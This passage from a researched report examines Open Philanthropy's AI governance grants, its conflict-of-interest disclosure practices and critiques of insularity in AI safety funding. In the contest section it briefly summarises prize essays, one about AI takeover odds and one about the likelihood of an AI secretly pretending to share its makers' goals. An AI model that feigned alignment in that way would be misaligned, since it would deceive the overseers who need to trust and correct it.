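It also warned that the grant might be premature, since the risks of advanced AI were still speculative, and that CSET might do harm by drawing regulators' attention too early. CSET planned to assess technology in countries of interest to US officials, and its lead analyst had been the CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology. Good information about Chinese AI could calm officials who overestimated it, but could also encourage the pursuit of superiority that Open Philanthropy feared. Open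 Philanthropy left this danger off its published list, though a scholar of arms races would probably have raised it if asked to review the plan.

### A wider network with a single main funder

Open Philanthropy looked further afield for judges of policy work than it had for technical research. Before it funded CSET, it spoke to leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking, who told it that Matheny was respected and well informed. They had built their careers and reputations outside effective altruism. However, they spoke on condition of anonymity, and Open Philanthropy reported only their opinions of Matheny. As with OpenAI, it published no outside review of the plan for CSET, which cost 110 times as much as MIRI's 2016 grant.

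The list of grantees was also broader. Muehlhauser's 2020 post lists 37 grants made since 2015 with some aim of improving AI governance, and he estimated that in 22 of them more than 90% of the money served that purpose. Only three of the 22 were clearly tied to FHI. Two went to FHI, and one went to Yale for Allan Dafoe, a year before Open Philanthropy funded his work at FHI. Most of the others went to established institutions such as the RAND Corporation, the Wilson Center and the Center for a New American Security. The other 15 grants had wider purposes and went mostly to familiar recipients, including FHI, the Future of Life Institute and the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

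Muehlhauser also did not require grantees to share his concerns. He knew that few people in AI governance were thinking about transformative AI, and he was willing to fund work on more immediate problems if he thought it would help in the long run. This was a change from 2016, when Karnofsky had preferred advisors with similar values. The change was partly a necessity, because too few like-minded people knew how Washington worked. Open Philanthropy also continued to fund the older network, and later gave GovAI $2,537,600 over two years through the Centre for Effective Altruism.

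Toner's appointment repeats the earlier pattern in a weaker form. Muehlhauser investigated a grant to a centre that employed his former colleague, and Open Philanthropy openly cited her experience on its own staff as one of the team's strengths. It did not explain whether she had discussed the centre with its staff before she joined. However, Matheny, who led the centre, had assembled the team. Open Philanthropy named eight founding members, and at least five had held government posts. Toner had also spent time in China and so had knowledge that few of Open Philanthropy's staff could have had. Someone hiring for a centre on AI and security in 2019 could easily have chosen her on merit.

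CSET's reliance on one funder threatened its independence more than hiring one of that funder's former employees did. The table lists its known grants from Open Philanthropy and from the Hewlett Foundation, another large American funder.

| Date | Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | $55,000,000 | Launch, over five years |
| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $8,000,000 | General support |
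| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $38,920,000 | General support, over three years |
| March 2022 | Hewlett Foundation | $3,000,000 | AI and cybersecurity project, over three years |
| October 2024 | Hewlett Foundation | $275,000 | General support, over one year |

Open Philanthropy's three grants to CSET total $101.9 million, about 31 times the total of the Hewlett Foundation's two. According to an article on CSET's website, the 2021 renewal was $42 million, somewhat more than Open Philanthropy's figure, and would support the centre through 2025. Researchers at a university can disagree with a funder in print without losing their posts, but the centre's managers must still consider who will fund it for the next five years.

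### Criticism of Open Philanthropy's influence on policy

As this spending grew, critics accused Open Philanthropy of having too much influence over how governments think about AI. They argue that when one foundation funds think tanks, fellowships and research on the same dangers, officials may hear its concerns from several apparently independent sources. Its grants give this argument some support. Besides CSET, Open Philanthropy has funded a Georgetown fellowship in AI and cybersecurity policy and given RAND $2.5 million. Other critics complain that its attention to future catastrophes distracts from the harm AI already does.

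Muehlhauser had been open about wanting influence. In 2020 he wrote that Open Philanthropy supported both research on AI governance and efforts to get good ideas adopted. His inspiration was the Nunn-Lugar Act, which paid to secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons. Two private foundations had funded a 1991 report on the danger from these weapons, and the president of one arranged for its authors to brief two senators, who introduced the law later that year. By 2013 the resulting programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

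Few people object to that use of private money, because the weapons already existed and the senators could judge the danger for themselves. Officials cannot inspect a future AI system, so they depend more on experts' judgment, and it matters more whether those experts all have the same funder.

Berger and Oehlsen replied to this kind of criticism in their retrospective, writing that Open Philanthropy wants AI safety to keep support from both American parties and funds experts who disagree with it and with one another. As an example, they cited two papers that *Politico* had discussed together in 2024, both from groups Open Philanthropy had funded. One found that language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and the other, from RAND, found that the models available at the time did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack. Open Philanthropy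 had also given the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk. Berger and Oehlsen added that many efforts to make AI safer now face well-financed opponents, so Open Philanthropy is far from the only rich participant in the debate.

These are good answers to the charge that Open Philanthropy pays only for conclusions it likes, but weaker answers to the charge that it decides which questions get attention, because both papers were about the kind of catastrophe it worries about most. Berger and Oehlsen largely conceded the critics' description on present harms. They wrote that they often found proposed regulation of smaller-scale harms too restrictive, and were typically sceptical of rules that would not reduce the worst risks. This is a defensible priority for a private donor, but people who have lost a job or a loan because of a faulty algorithm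 have no comparable foundation to advocate for them.

Their retrospective also marks a change of emphasis since 2019, when Open Philanthropy criticised officials for concentrating on technological superiority. Berger and Oehlsen thought it very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries. The two positions are compatible, since a government can try to stay ahead and also prevent accidents, but it is much easier to win support for the later one in Washington.

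### Policy roles in 2026

Toner's best-known policy role after CSET's founding was her seat on OpenAI's board, and she was still answering questions about it in court in spring 2026. Muehlhauser stayed at Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, and came to lead all its grantmaking on AI governance.

In July 2026 Muehlhauser gave up part of that job. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) announced that Watney, whom Muehlhauser had helped recruit, would take over American AI policy, along with government relations and a fund for economic growth. Muehlhauser kept international policy, and Coefficient Giving's *Luke Muehlhauser* gives his title as managing director for AI governance and international policy.

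Watney had spent his career at Washington policy institutes, including the centre-left Progressive Policy Institute and the free-market R Street Institute, so his appointment fits the aim of working with both parties. He had also co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Open Philanthropy had supported since its early days. Toner had made the opposite move, from Open Philanthropy to a centre it funded. Open Philanthropy already knew Watney's work well when it hired him, as it had known Dewey's in 2015.

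Coefficient Giving said in a recruitment notice, *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, that it expected its new AI policy grantmakers to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year. When it announced Watney's appointment, it did not say who would judge future applications from the institute he had just left.

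## How ties to grantees were disclosed, and why disclosure was cut back

Until August 2017, Open Philanthropy often listed ties like Watney's on its grant pages. The 2015 competition page named housemates and former employers, and the OpenAI page mentioned Karnofsky's engagement. Open Philanthropy then stopped publishing these lists by default and took most of the old ones down.

### How common the ties were

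On 12 August 2017, the GitHub user riceissa (2017) posted a table of 202 Open Philanthropy grants and marked the 26 for which Open Philanthropy had disclosed a relationship. These were 6 of the 11 grants on AI risk (55%) and 20 of the 191 grants in other fields (10%). The six AI grants accounted for 83% of the money granted for AI risk, or 46% excluding OpenAI.

The table omits the two grants to Liang at Stanford and the one to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, perhaps because Open Philanthropy had not yet published them. If none of the three had a disclosure, the share of AI grants with one falls to 43%, still about four times the share for other grants. Some grants without a disclosure may also have involved ties that nobody recorded, and a programme officer who lists every acquaintance will appear to have more ties than one who is less careful.

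A day earlier, riceissa had posted counts of the people named in the disclosures. Staff or advisors from the AI circle appeared in all six AI disclosures. The technical advisors appeared in three, for the grants to MIRI, OpenAI and Montreal, and Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its advisors' opinions for these grants. The 2015 list had covered only staff, so by 2016 Open Philanthropy had begun to disclose advisors' ties too. The counts do not distinguish close friendships from slight professional connections.

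### Why Open Philanthropy stopped

Open Philanthropy wrote in its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* that it cut back disclosure because some disclosures had seemed to intrude unnecessarily on the privacy of staff and grantees, and because its thinking about what was important to publish had changed. It kept a few old disclosures that people had already discussed in public or that readers needed to understand the basic case for a grant. These included the disclosure for its grant to OpenAI, where the whole case depended on a partnership between the two organisations.

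The second reason was the cost of transparency, which Open Philanthropy had called significant in an earlier post but outweighed by benefits such as credibility with readers. By September 2016, it saw the benefits as smaller relative to the costs. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, wrote that two blog posts on AI risk had taken more than 70 hours of his time and still gave only a broad outline of his reasons. The general public offered few useful criticisms, so Open Philanthropy relied mostly on the communities that knew each subject best. Karnofsky also thought that readers could misinterpret its work on AI, which would hurt its reputation and its ability to hire.

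These are good reasons not to explain every grant at length, but they hardly apply to relationship disclosures, which can be as short as the two sentences written for OpenAI. The communities that Karnofsky relied on for criticism needed the disclosures least, since people in a small field generally know who lives with whom, so outsiders lost the most. Karnofsky added that programme officers tended not to publish notes of conversations with close contacts, so the closest relationships already left the least public record.

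Privacy is the better reason for cutting back disclosure. A disclosure often exposes someone, such as a housemate or partner, who never chose a public role and may have no say in the matter. But Open Philanthropy could disclose a tie without naming anyone, as it had with the paid advisor who applied to the 2015 competition. This works less well when the grantee is a single person, because any description of the tie then identifies the grantee.

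Taking down old lists of ties protected privacy only partly, because the 2015 page that Open Philanthropy published on GiveWell's website kept its full list. On its own website, Open Philanthropy removed the disclosures from the page about its 2016 grant to MIRI. It still explains there that it avoided older papers because of possible conflicts involving Christiano, so a reader can learn how it handled one tie but not what the others were.

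Readers can still work out some professional ties, though not friendships, from other information Open Philanthropy publishes. It often names the investigator on a grant page. For example, it named Dewey as the investigator of a $100,000 renewal for AI Impacts, paid through MIRI, and anyone who knows that he was once a research associate at MIRI can make the connection. Its 2017 update on the competition mentioned Dewey's earlier work for the Future of Life Institute in the main text, where it helped readers judge the assessment.

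### What donors and forum users objected to

Vipul Naik, the donor who wrote about the change that August, also quoted to Karnofsky a 2007 post of Karnofsky's own that criticised how large foundations made decisions worth millions of dollars. Karnofsky replied about public debate in general, saying he still valued it but now saw fewer benefits and greater drawbacks in it than he once had.

One user on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that other foundations required employees with a conflict to withdraw from the decision, while Open Philanthropy only weighed the conflict internally. Another said that if Open Philanthropy made a grant like the OpenAI one today, the public might never hear about the ties. This objection is correct, because Open Philanthropy reserved the right to publish a tie when that would help others learn from its work or give more effectively, but did not list checking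 its own fairness as a purpose.

One user in the discussion asked another commenter to delete a reference to somebody else's relationship, because that person had not consented and the existing examples were enough for a good conversation. The request gave people who wanted more disclosure a reason against it, since disclosure could intrude on a real couple's privacy.

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it said the old name had signalled an unusual level of transparency, which had not scaled well. One reader replied that this transparency was what had attracted them.

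### The current rules

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of internal rules that may be more detailed. It defines a conflict of interest as an actual or perceived conflict between a person's private interests and their official duties. The procedure for grants is roughly as follows:

1. Every grant investigator keeps a list of relationships that might overlap with their grants. It covers family, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and people they have mentored, and anyone who supports them financially. They update it at least once a year.
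2. The legal team reviews the list, consulting the organisation's leaders and sometimes the investigator.
3. The legal team recommends a measure. The mildest is to tell the other people who must approve the grant. A stronger one is to have an independent reviewer evaluate it, and the strongest is to take the investigator off the grant altogether.
4. At the start of each investigation or renewal, the investigator makes sure that their manager and the other approvers know about the conflict and the measure.

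The choice of measure depends on how strong the conflict is, how likely it is to cause bias or look unfair, and whether reasonable alternative reviewers are available. The public summary does not list any tie that leads to automatic removal. Considering whether alternatives are available is sensible, but it weakens the safeguard in small fields, where conflicts are more common because people often know each other, and there are fewer substitutes.

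In August 2025 Open Philanthropy said its legal team prepared a list of "material conflicts" that required the investigator to take certain steps. Coefficient Giving now says the team "recommends" measures, though this may be only an edit, since it still refers to the steps as required. More importantly, it now generally discourages its staff from joining the boards of grantees or potential grantees, because a director owes loyalty and confidentiality to the other organisation, and suggests attending as an observer instead. The new policy would discourage a seat like Karnofsky's at OpenAI, which was the main point of the 2017 grant, unless special conditions applied.

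Two gaps matter for the early AI grants. First, the rules cover "team members", but it is unclear from the summary whether this includes outside technical advisors. Some funders are explicit about advisors. Margaret A. Cargill Philanthropies' *Conflict of Interest Policy*, which governs a group of American foundations, binds board-appointed advisors as well as directors and employees. Second, Coefficient Giving does not explain who reviews a conflict involving one of the leaders its legal team consults. In 2017 the person with the closest ties to OpenAI was Open Philanthropy's executive director.

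### When a friend applies

In 2025 Open Philanthropy cited a staff member investigating a grant to a friend as an example of a conflict of interest. For instance, a programme officer for AI safety might investigate a close friend's application for $300,000 to study ways of testing AI systems at a university.

The friend should already be on the officer's list. If not, she should report the friendship as soon as she can foresee the application. Coefficient Giving promises never to hold excessive disclosure against anyone, while failing to disclose may count as poor performance. The legal team then considers how close the friendship is. If a colleague knows the field equally well, he can easily take over the investigation. If she is the only person on the staff who understands the proposal, the team may let her continue and ask an independent reviewer to evaluate it too. Either way, the people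 who approve the grant know about the friendship. If the friend later gives her a $60 bottle of wine that she cannot politely refuse, she must report that too.

Before August 2017, the grant page would probably have mentioned the officer's friendship with the grantee. After that, the public would normally see only the recipient, the amount and perhaps the officer's name. A rejected applicant who suspected favouritism could not find out whether the officer had a conflict of interest or had recused herself.

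### How a public funder would have treated the advisors

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the computer science research at American universities, relies on outside scientists to review proposals. It asks them to declare specific ties, including a job at the applicant's institution, a family relationship, having been the applicant's thesis advisor or student, and having worked on a project or paper with the applicant in the past four years. It also asks about other relationships, such as close friendship, that might affect the reviewer's judgment or appear to. An NSF official decides what to do, and a panellist with a conflict normally takes no part in discussing that proposal.

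The effect of these rules on the four technical advisors would have varied by decision. Amodei could have judged most of the applications to the 2015 competition, withdrawing only for friends and recent co-authors. Christiano's place in the 2016 review of MIRI would have been doubtful. The NSF rule applies to people rather than papers, so he could not have reviewed even a new paper by someone he had written with in the previous four years. He was also the advisor most optimistic about MIRI, so a stricter rule might have led to a harsher verdict by removing him from the panel.

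Amodei and Christiano would have been disqualified from advising on the OpenAI grant because they worked for OpenAI. Steinhardt and Olah had written the 2016 safety agenda with both of them and with John Schulman of OpenAI. Until mid-2020, that paper alone would have disqualified Steinhardt and Olah from advising on any proposal with one of those three as lead researcher. But a general grant to an institution has no named lead researcher, so Steinhardt and Olah might have been allowed to advise on it.

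The NSF, however, would not have satisfied the critics on openness, because it keeps its reviewers' identities confidential and does not publish their ties. It guards against conflicts of interest through fixed rules, a large supply of reviewers, and officials who mostly have no stake in the result. Open Philanthropy had more discretion and far fewer reviewers to choose from, so it relied more on publishing ties to keep its decisions honest.

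### What strict exclusion would cost

The NSF's rules would be hard to apply to a young field, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose 30 people are competent to judge AI safety research and each has a disqualifying tie to 12 of the others. If three of them apply as a team and ties are random, each of the other 27 has about a 20% chance of having no ties to the applicants, which leaves five or six judges. In a field of 300 people with the same number of ties each, about 260 would be left.

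The figures are invented, and real ties are not random. Friends tend to share friends, so excluding people with ties would probably leave a few more judges than in the example, but mostly from rival groups. For MIRI, this could have meant choosing between people who had worked with it and people who preferred another approach. It was therefore reasonable for Open Philanthropy not to rule out grants to people its staff knew in 2016, when it said it could find few people clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work. This becomes less reasonable as the field grows, and by the time of the current policy there were far more than a few dozen people to ask.

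A funder that cannot do without advice from informed friends of its grantees has, if anything, more reason to disclose those friendships, so that others can check what the advisers did. It can handle conflicts well in private, but outsiders have to take that on trust. Coefficient Giving could protect privacy and still publish, once a year, how many grants in each field involved a declared conflict and how often it brought in an independent reviewer or removed the investigator. In 2017 riceissa compiled something close to the first of these counts from the published disclosures.

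## The charge of insularity, the replies and where the people went

Counting ties, as riceissa did in 2017, shows how close a funder is to its grantees. Scholars and journalists have since made the larger charge that a few like-minded people decided what the field of AI safety would study. Most of their evidence comes from the 2020s, when the field had grown well beyond the circle of 2014 to 2018, so it applies only partly to the early grants.

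### Scholarly studies of the network

*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a book chapter by Campos and Schiff, described a shift of power in 2015 and 2016 among the donors and organisations concerned with extreme AI risk. Until then MIRI and FHI had supplied most of the ideas. The people who took over were less pessimistic about making AI safe and expected its abilities to grow gradually, which would leave time to learn from experiments. Campos and Schiff named Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky as people who embodied the new outlook. Amodei and Christiano were advisors to Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky ran.

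By 2023 Open Philanthropy had given the field $330 million, according to the chapter, and this let it express its "strategic preferences and ideology through numerous channels". Campos and Schiff also noted that the people building potentially dangerous AI move in the same social circles as the people trying to prevent the harm, as if oil executives and environmental activists were close friends. They thought this might stop the main organisations from funding work that AI companies would find too hostile.

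They gave no example of a proposal that a funder turned down for this reason, and their chapter relies on published commentary, not grant records. They also gave some of the arguments in the funders' defence. A new field has no degrees or track records, so its first funders must choose people without the usual signs of competence. Grantmakers who know advanced machine learning are hard to hire and keep, so a funder has to consult outsiders. And because the feared catastrophe has never happened, nobody can measure success by counting, as conservationists count species. This lack of measurable results also supports the critics, because a mistake shared by a whole group lasts longest when no result can expose it.

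Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, looked at how the group sustains itself. They called it an epistemic community, meaning one with its own shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and studied four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They opened with an imaginary student who reads *Superintelligence* in a campus group, takes a job building language models, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the community's forums, with the community informing each of these decisions.

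This is a good account of how a consensus could form without anyone enforcing it. But Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine other communities in depth, so their study cannot show that AI safety is more closed than other young specialties, most of which also have their own jargon and a few people who know everybody. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) drew on the study's account of the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation. As a remedy, it proposed a code of conduct requiring researchers to share their materials publicly and document their tests, so that outsiders could challenge their claims. Muehlhauser's 2017 guide to reasoning transparency had a similar aim but was not binding.

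### The critics from AI ethics

AI ethics, a field neighbouring AI safety, studies harms such as bias and loss of privacy, mostly in systems already in use. Its best-known critic of effective altruism is the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who left Google in a dispute over a paper on language models. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, described an "overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley that had gained alarming influence. She argued that its ideology was driving AI research and had created a race to build harmful systems in the name of safety.

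Her description of the group fits the early circle fairly well. Toner was the only woman among its nine staff and advisors, Beckstead and Dewey came from Oxford, and most of the others worked in or near Silicon Valley. This is a reason to look for blind spots, but not evidence of any particular one. The claim about a race is more serious, and the OpenAI grant is the best evidence for it from the early years. One reader in the effective altruism community objected that Gebru had inferred too much from some safety funders' investments in AI companies, and had assumed that the research must serve their financial interests.

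Gebru went further in a paper with the philosopher Émile Torres. DAIR, the research institute she founded, introduces the paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres traced the ambition to build artificial general intelligence through these movements back to eugenics. Even if the history is right, it cannot show that a particular grant was a mistake. Open Philanthropy's university grants paid for work such as safe exploration by robots, which engineers with no interest in any of the seven movements also do.

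Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, made a narrower argument that is harder to answer. Writing in *Science* as the British government prepared an AI safety summit, they said the prevailing technical agenda could not address critical questions about advanced AI. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies the technology together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers. That agenda owes a lot to the circle. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credited the 2016 paper by Open Philanthropy's four advisors and their co-authors with turning philosophical worries into a technical research programme, and wrote that effective altruism had heavily influenced the field's direction.

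All four advisors were machine learning researchers, so they naturally saw machine learning problems. Open Philanthropy looked outside that field for its policy work, but it chose the leaders of its Georgetown think tank for their knowledge of national security. Nobody in the early circle had studied how automated decisions affect people, and Open Philanthropy's main advisors on AI safety would have had little reason to suggest consulting someone who had.

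Money still divides the two fields. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with experts from both fields about research on human subjects. The experts liked conferences that brought the fields together but felt they still leaned towards safety, because "the safety groups have money and presence". One had trouble finding the right people to talk to in human-centred AI. These are interviewees' impressions, and they concern the field ten years after the early grants.

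Safety researchers are not solely to blame for the divide. Campos and Schiff pointed out that Gebru and other ethics researchers severely criticised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development because it emphasised extinction, although Gebru had wanted to start a "Slow AI" movement the year before.

Some of these critics distrust mainstream computer science as well. Ahmed and colleagues' study appeared in a special issue of a journal, and according to Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors thought that a small group of rich industrialists appeared to constrain what could appear in computer science publications. If so, trying to cure insularity with more review by established computer scientists would replace one narrow set of judges with another.

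### Criticism from people the funder supports

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* is the fullest journalistic version of the charge. Transformer disclosed that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, which makes the criticism more credible, since the article probably wasn't easy to publish. The funding also illustrates how hard it is to find a well-informed commentator on the subject whom Coefficient Giving does not pay.

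Its reporter found that AI safety researchers had good reasons for avoiding universities. Peer review is slow, and the head of one safety nonprofit said that three months at the frontier of AI was like three years elsewhere. Many computer scientists had also dismissed the subject. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics had thought it "very fringe". But when Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they did not publish in the usual venues, one answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

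The article's example of the harm was mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network computes its answers and had become very popular with young safety researchers. Specialists in language processing complained that the newcomers ignored academic venues and kept rediscovering existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm misguided and blamed the leaders of Anthropic and "associated grantmakers". Olah, one of the early circle, did much to establish the subject. But a subject can also become popular because its first results are good, and the article did not identify a grant that went to the wrong person because of a friendship. The people Transformer interviewed generally thought that colleagues handled such tensions in good faith.

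Critics inside effective altruism worry more about AI companies than about universities. One wrote on a forum that Open Philanthropy was reluctant to fund anyone trying to stop the companies from racing ahead, and linked this to its staff's ties with Anthropic and to Moskovitz's investment in the company. Another user replied that the field outside the companies was simply small, with few exciting projects to fund, and that much of the money for technical research went to academics the community had barely heard of.

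Muehlhauser also answered such complaints in *lukeprog's Quick takes*, posted under his forum name. He saw a growing number of misconceptions about what his team funded and why. He argued that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working out of sight for years, and that public argument was only a small part of what was needed. His examples included export controls and the companies' own safety policies. This is a reasonable view of how policy gets made, but it means outsiders must take the results of private work on trust.

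### The opposite complaint

People close to MIRI make nearly the opposite complaint. They think Open Philanthropy cared too much about seeming respectable to mainstream researchers and relied on advisors who were too calm about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and so had a stake in the answer, set out this complaint in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025) and invited people with inside knowledge to refute it.

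Yudkowsky believed that two estimates had controlled the funding. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compared the computation needed to train an AI with that done by biological brains and by evolution, and estimated a median date for transformative AI about 30 years away. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5%. Yudkowsky recalled staff telling him in person that these reports represented Open Philanthropy's view, and that MIRI should expect its own funding to depend on them.

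He wanted evidence that, before ChatGPT appeared, people who expected AI sooner or feared it more had decided where substantial sums went. He said he would not be impressed to hear that Open Philanthropy had tolerated dissent or invited dissenters to give talks. His test is demanding but fair, because it shows whether disagreement could change a decision.

A commenter who had worked at Russell's centre in Berkeley agreed that 30 years and roughly 10% fairly summarised Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020, but doubted that these beliefs had much effect on technical grants, because people usually plan for the case in which AI arrives soon, where their work can have the most effect. Open Philanthropy's staff had once even refused to tell the centre what they believed, in case grantees adapted their research to it. Another commenter quoted Karnofsky's 2016 statement that he would not have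 given AI such priority without a better than 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. Yudkowsky replied that a funder who says the danger is probably distant and unlikely to be fatal tends to attract papers that do more harm than good.

The commenters had only hearsay to support the charge that Open Philanthropy deferred to mainstream academics. One had heard that the professors whom staff interviewed about possible AI grants all dismissed MIRI as cranks, and that the staff feared for their own credibility. The commenter thought this account fitted the 2016 grant, whose size Open Philanthropy had chosen partly as a signal, but it fits the much larger 2017 renewal less well.

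One commenter recalled attending a private talk in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or regarded as senior advisors on AI. By this account, the speakers took seriously the idea that advanced AI might come soon, but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that saying so would encourage others to build it. Outsiders can't verify the account, but if it is accurate, the public record left out advisors' opinions that mattered to anyone trying to check the funder's reasoning.

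Nobody can yet say whether Cotra's forecast or Yudkowsky's was better. One commenter noted that Yudkowsky had made a half-serious bet that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and calculated that his implied forecast would beat Cotra's if an AI capable of killing everyone arrived before 2037. The commenter gave this a probability of about 55%.

Complaints from opposite directions do not necessarily cancel out, though it would be convenient for Open Philanthropy to conclude that they do. Each side could have found a real fault, and both agree that the assumptions of a few people decided where the money went.

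### The AI Worldviews Contest

The usual replies to the general charge of insularity are that few people knew the subject in 2015 and that Open Philanthropy did consult outsiders, for example, about MIRI's papers. In 2023 it also paid people to argue against its views.

The AI Worldviews Contest offered prizes for essays that could inform Open Philanthropy's thinking about when artificial general intelligence might arrive and how likely it was to end in catastrophe. An essay could do this by shifting a judge's estimate, clarifying a concept, or identifying the question a disagreement depended on. The judges, who worked for Open Philanthropy, divided $225,000 among six entries.

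| Prize | Main argument |
|---|---|
| $50,000 | Financial markets do not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years |
| $50,000 | Human evolution is no evidence that an AI's abilities will suddenly outrun the training that keeps it safe |
| $37,500 | An AI that secretly pretends to share its makers' goals is less than 1% likely to arise by default |
| $37,500 | Comparisons with other kinds of event give a starting estimate of the odds of an AI takeover |
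| $25,000 | An AI trained to imitate people would probably not threaten humanity's survival |
| $25,000 | Once uncertainty about each step is taken seriously, most plausible futures are much safer than the average estimate suggests |

The first argument is based on interest rates. People who expect to be far richer in 20 years, or dead, have little reason to save now. If investors expected either, savings would be scarce and borrowers would have to offer much higher inflation-adjusted rates than they did. A critic who had already published a rebuttal was puzzled that the essay won.

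Berger and Oehlsen later wrote that the Forecasting Research Institute had won the top prize, but it was not among the six winners. Their broader point still holds, because the winning essays did challenge the funder's views.

Readers asked whether any essay had changed a judge's mind. One of the contest's organisers answered that Open Philanthropy had no single view, that other employees might have picked other winners, and that the entries had not changed the judges' opinions very much overall. He added that the judges had been looking for the best challenges, so the winners were naturally less worried about AI than the judges were. He did not name an estimate that had changed. Another reader was upset because the list of winners made it look as if Open Philanthropy was becoming less concerned just as the danger became urgent.

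The contest is poor evidence that dissent could change a decision. The funder's own staff set the questions and chose the winners, who all disagreed with the staff in the same direction. An entrant who shared Gebru's view, unlike one who shared Yudkowsky's, would have had to begin by disputing the questions. Still, few foundations would spend $225,000 on their opponents, and the judges did not have to accept arguments they found weak.

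### Who was left to judge the technical grants

Staffing explains much of Open Philanthropy's reliance on advisors. Dewey, who had run the early AI programme, left before May 2021. Cotra later wrote that she was the only person at Open Philanthropy who focused mainly on funding technical research, and that she had begun making grants in November 2022. If nobody else had that job in between, the field's largest funder went without a specialist technical grantmaker for at least 18 months. It continued to make grants, including one to Dewey.

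Readers found it strange that an organisation that had given more than $300 million to reduce AI risk had only one specialist. That person could not have examined proposals in many branches of machine learning without asking someone else, and a rejected applicant could not count on a second opinion from inside. The early arrangement, in which four outside advisors supported one programme officer, was more than a temporary response to the shortage of experts in 2015, because Open Philanthropy still had very few technical staff when it had far more money and a larger field to recruit from.

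Cotra's career resembles that of the student Ahmed and colleagues imagined. She founded an effective altruist student group at Berkeley and joined as a research analyst in July 2016, according to Open Philanthropy's *Ajeya Cotra*. She had a degree in electrical engineering and computer science, and none of the staff who judged MIRI's papers in 2016 was known for such a degree. She led the technical grants in 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, and then became a senior advisor.

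Peter Favaloro, another grantmaker, announced that he was setting up a second technical team and would hold an open call for applications. He also reported that when Open Philanthropy had looked for good opportunities it was missing, it had found surprisingly few that were excellent and ready to fund. This supports the defence that the field was small. But the people whose reach was in question also judged what counted as excellent. An open call is a better way to find out whether they were missing good opportunities, because strangers can apply.

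### Where the people went

Muehlhauser and Toner moved into policy. The table gives the later paths of the rest of the circle.

| Person | Early role | Later posts |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Advisor | Led safety work at OpenAI; left to co-found Anthropic, which he runs |
| Chris Olah | Advisor | Worked at OpenAI; co-founded Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Advisor | Led alignment research at OpenAI, 2017 to 2021; founded the Alignment Research Center; joined the US government's AI safety body; OpenAI Foundation board from September 2026 |
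| Jacob Steinhardt | Advisor | Professor at Berkeley; co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI systems |
| Nick Beckstead | Staff | Chief executive of the FTX Future Fund; policy lead at the Center for AI Safety; co-founder and chief executive of the Secure AI Project |
| Daniel Dewey | Staff | Independent work on two grants from Open Philanthropy, $350,000 in all |
| Howie Lempel | Staff | Chief executive of the careers charity 80,000 Hours |
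| Holden Karnofsky | Head | Visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, 2024; joined Anthropic in 2025 |

The advisors' careers are impressive evidence that Karnofsky was a good judge of people. In 2016 he described three of them as fairly junior. Within ten years Amodei and Olah had co-founded Anthropic, one of the world's leading AI companies, and Christiano had helped to develop the training method behind modern chatbots. Open Philanthropy's grants cannot explain much of this, because Amodei and Olah earned their salaries at Google and OpenAI, and Anthropic raised most of its money from investors.

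But talented deep learning researchers did extraordinarily well in those years whether or not they knew Karnofsky. Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman, who were not among his advisors, helped found OpenAI. Someone who befriended four strong deep learning researchers in 2013 for any other reason might now be able to point to similar careers. The advisors' careers show that they were able, which few critics have denied, but are weaker evidence that Karnofsky could distinguish good judgment about AI risk from talent in machine learning.

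The early circle gained influence, but people disagree about whether that influence has made AI safer. Campos and Schiff described two sides. One argues that OpenAI and Anthropic care much more about the risks than their competitors do. The other holds that these companies have done the most to speed up AI, and that their safety research does not make up for it. Someone on the second side would consider Anthropic's rise the early circle's greatest mistake.

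The staff's later careers depended more on the network. Dewey's first grant paid for reports to help junior researchers find useful alignment projects, and Open Philanthropy let him review its description of the grant before publication. His second grant, according to Open Philanthropy, supported a website about AI as a global risk and proposals for safety experiments. Lempel went to lead a charity that his former employer funded. They had relevant experience, but being appointed by friends is only weak evidence that those friends' earlier opinions were right.

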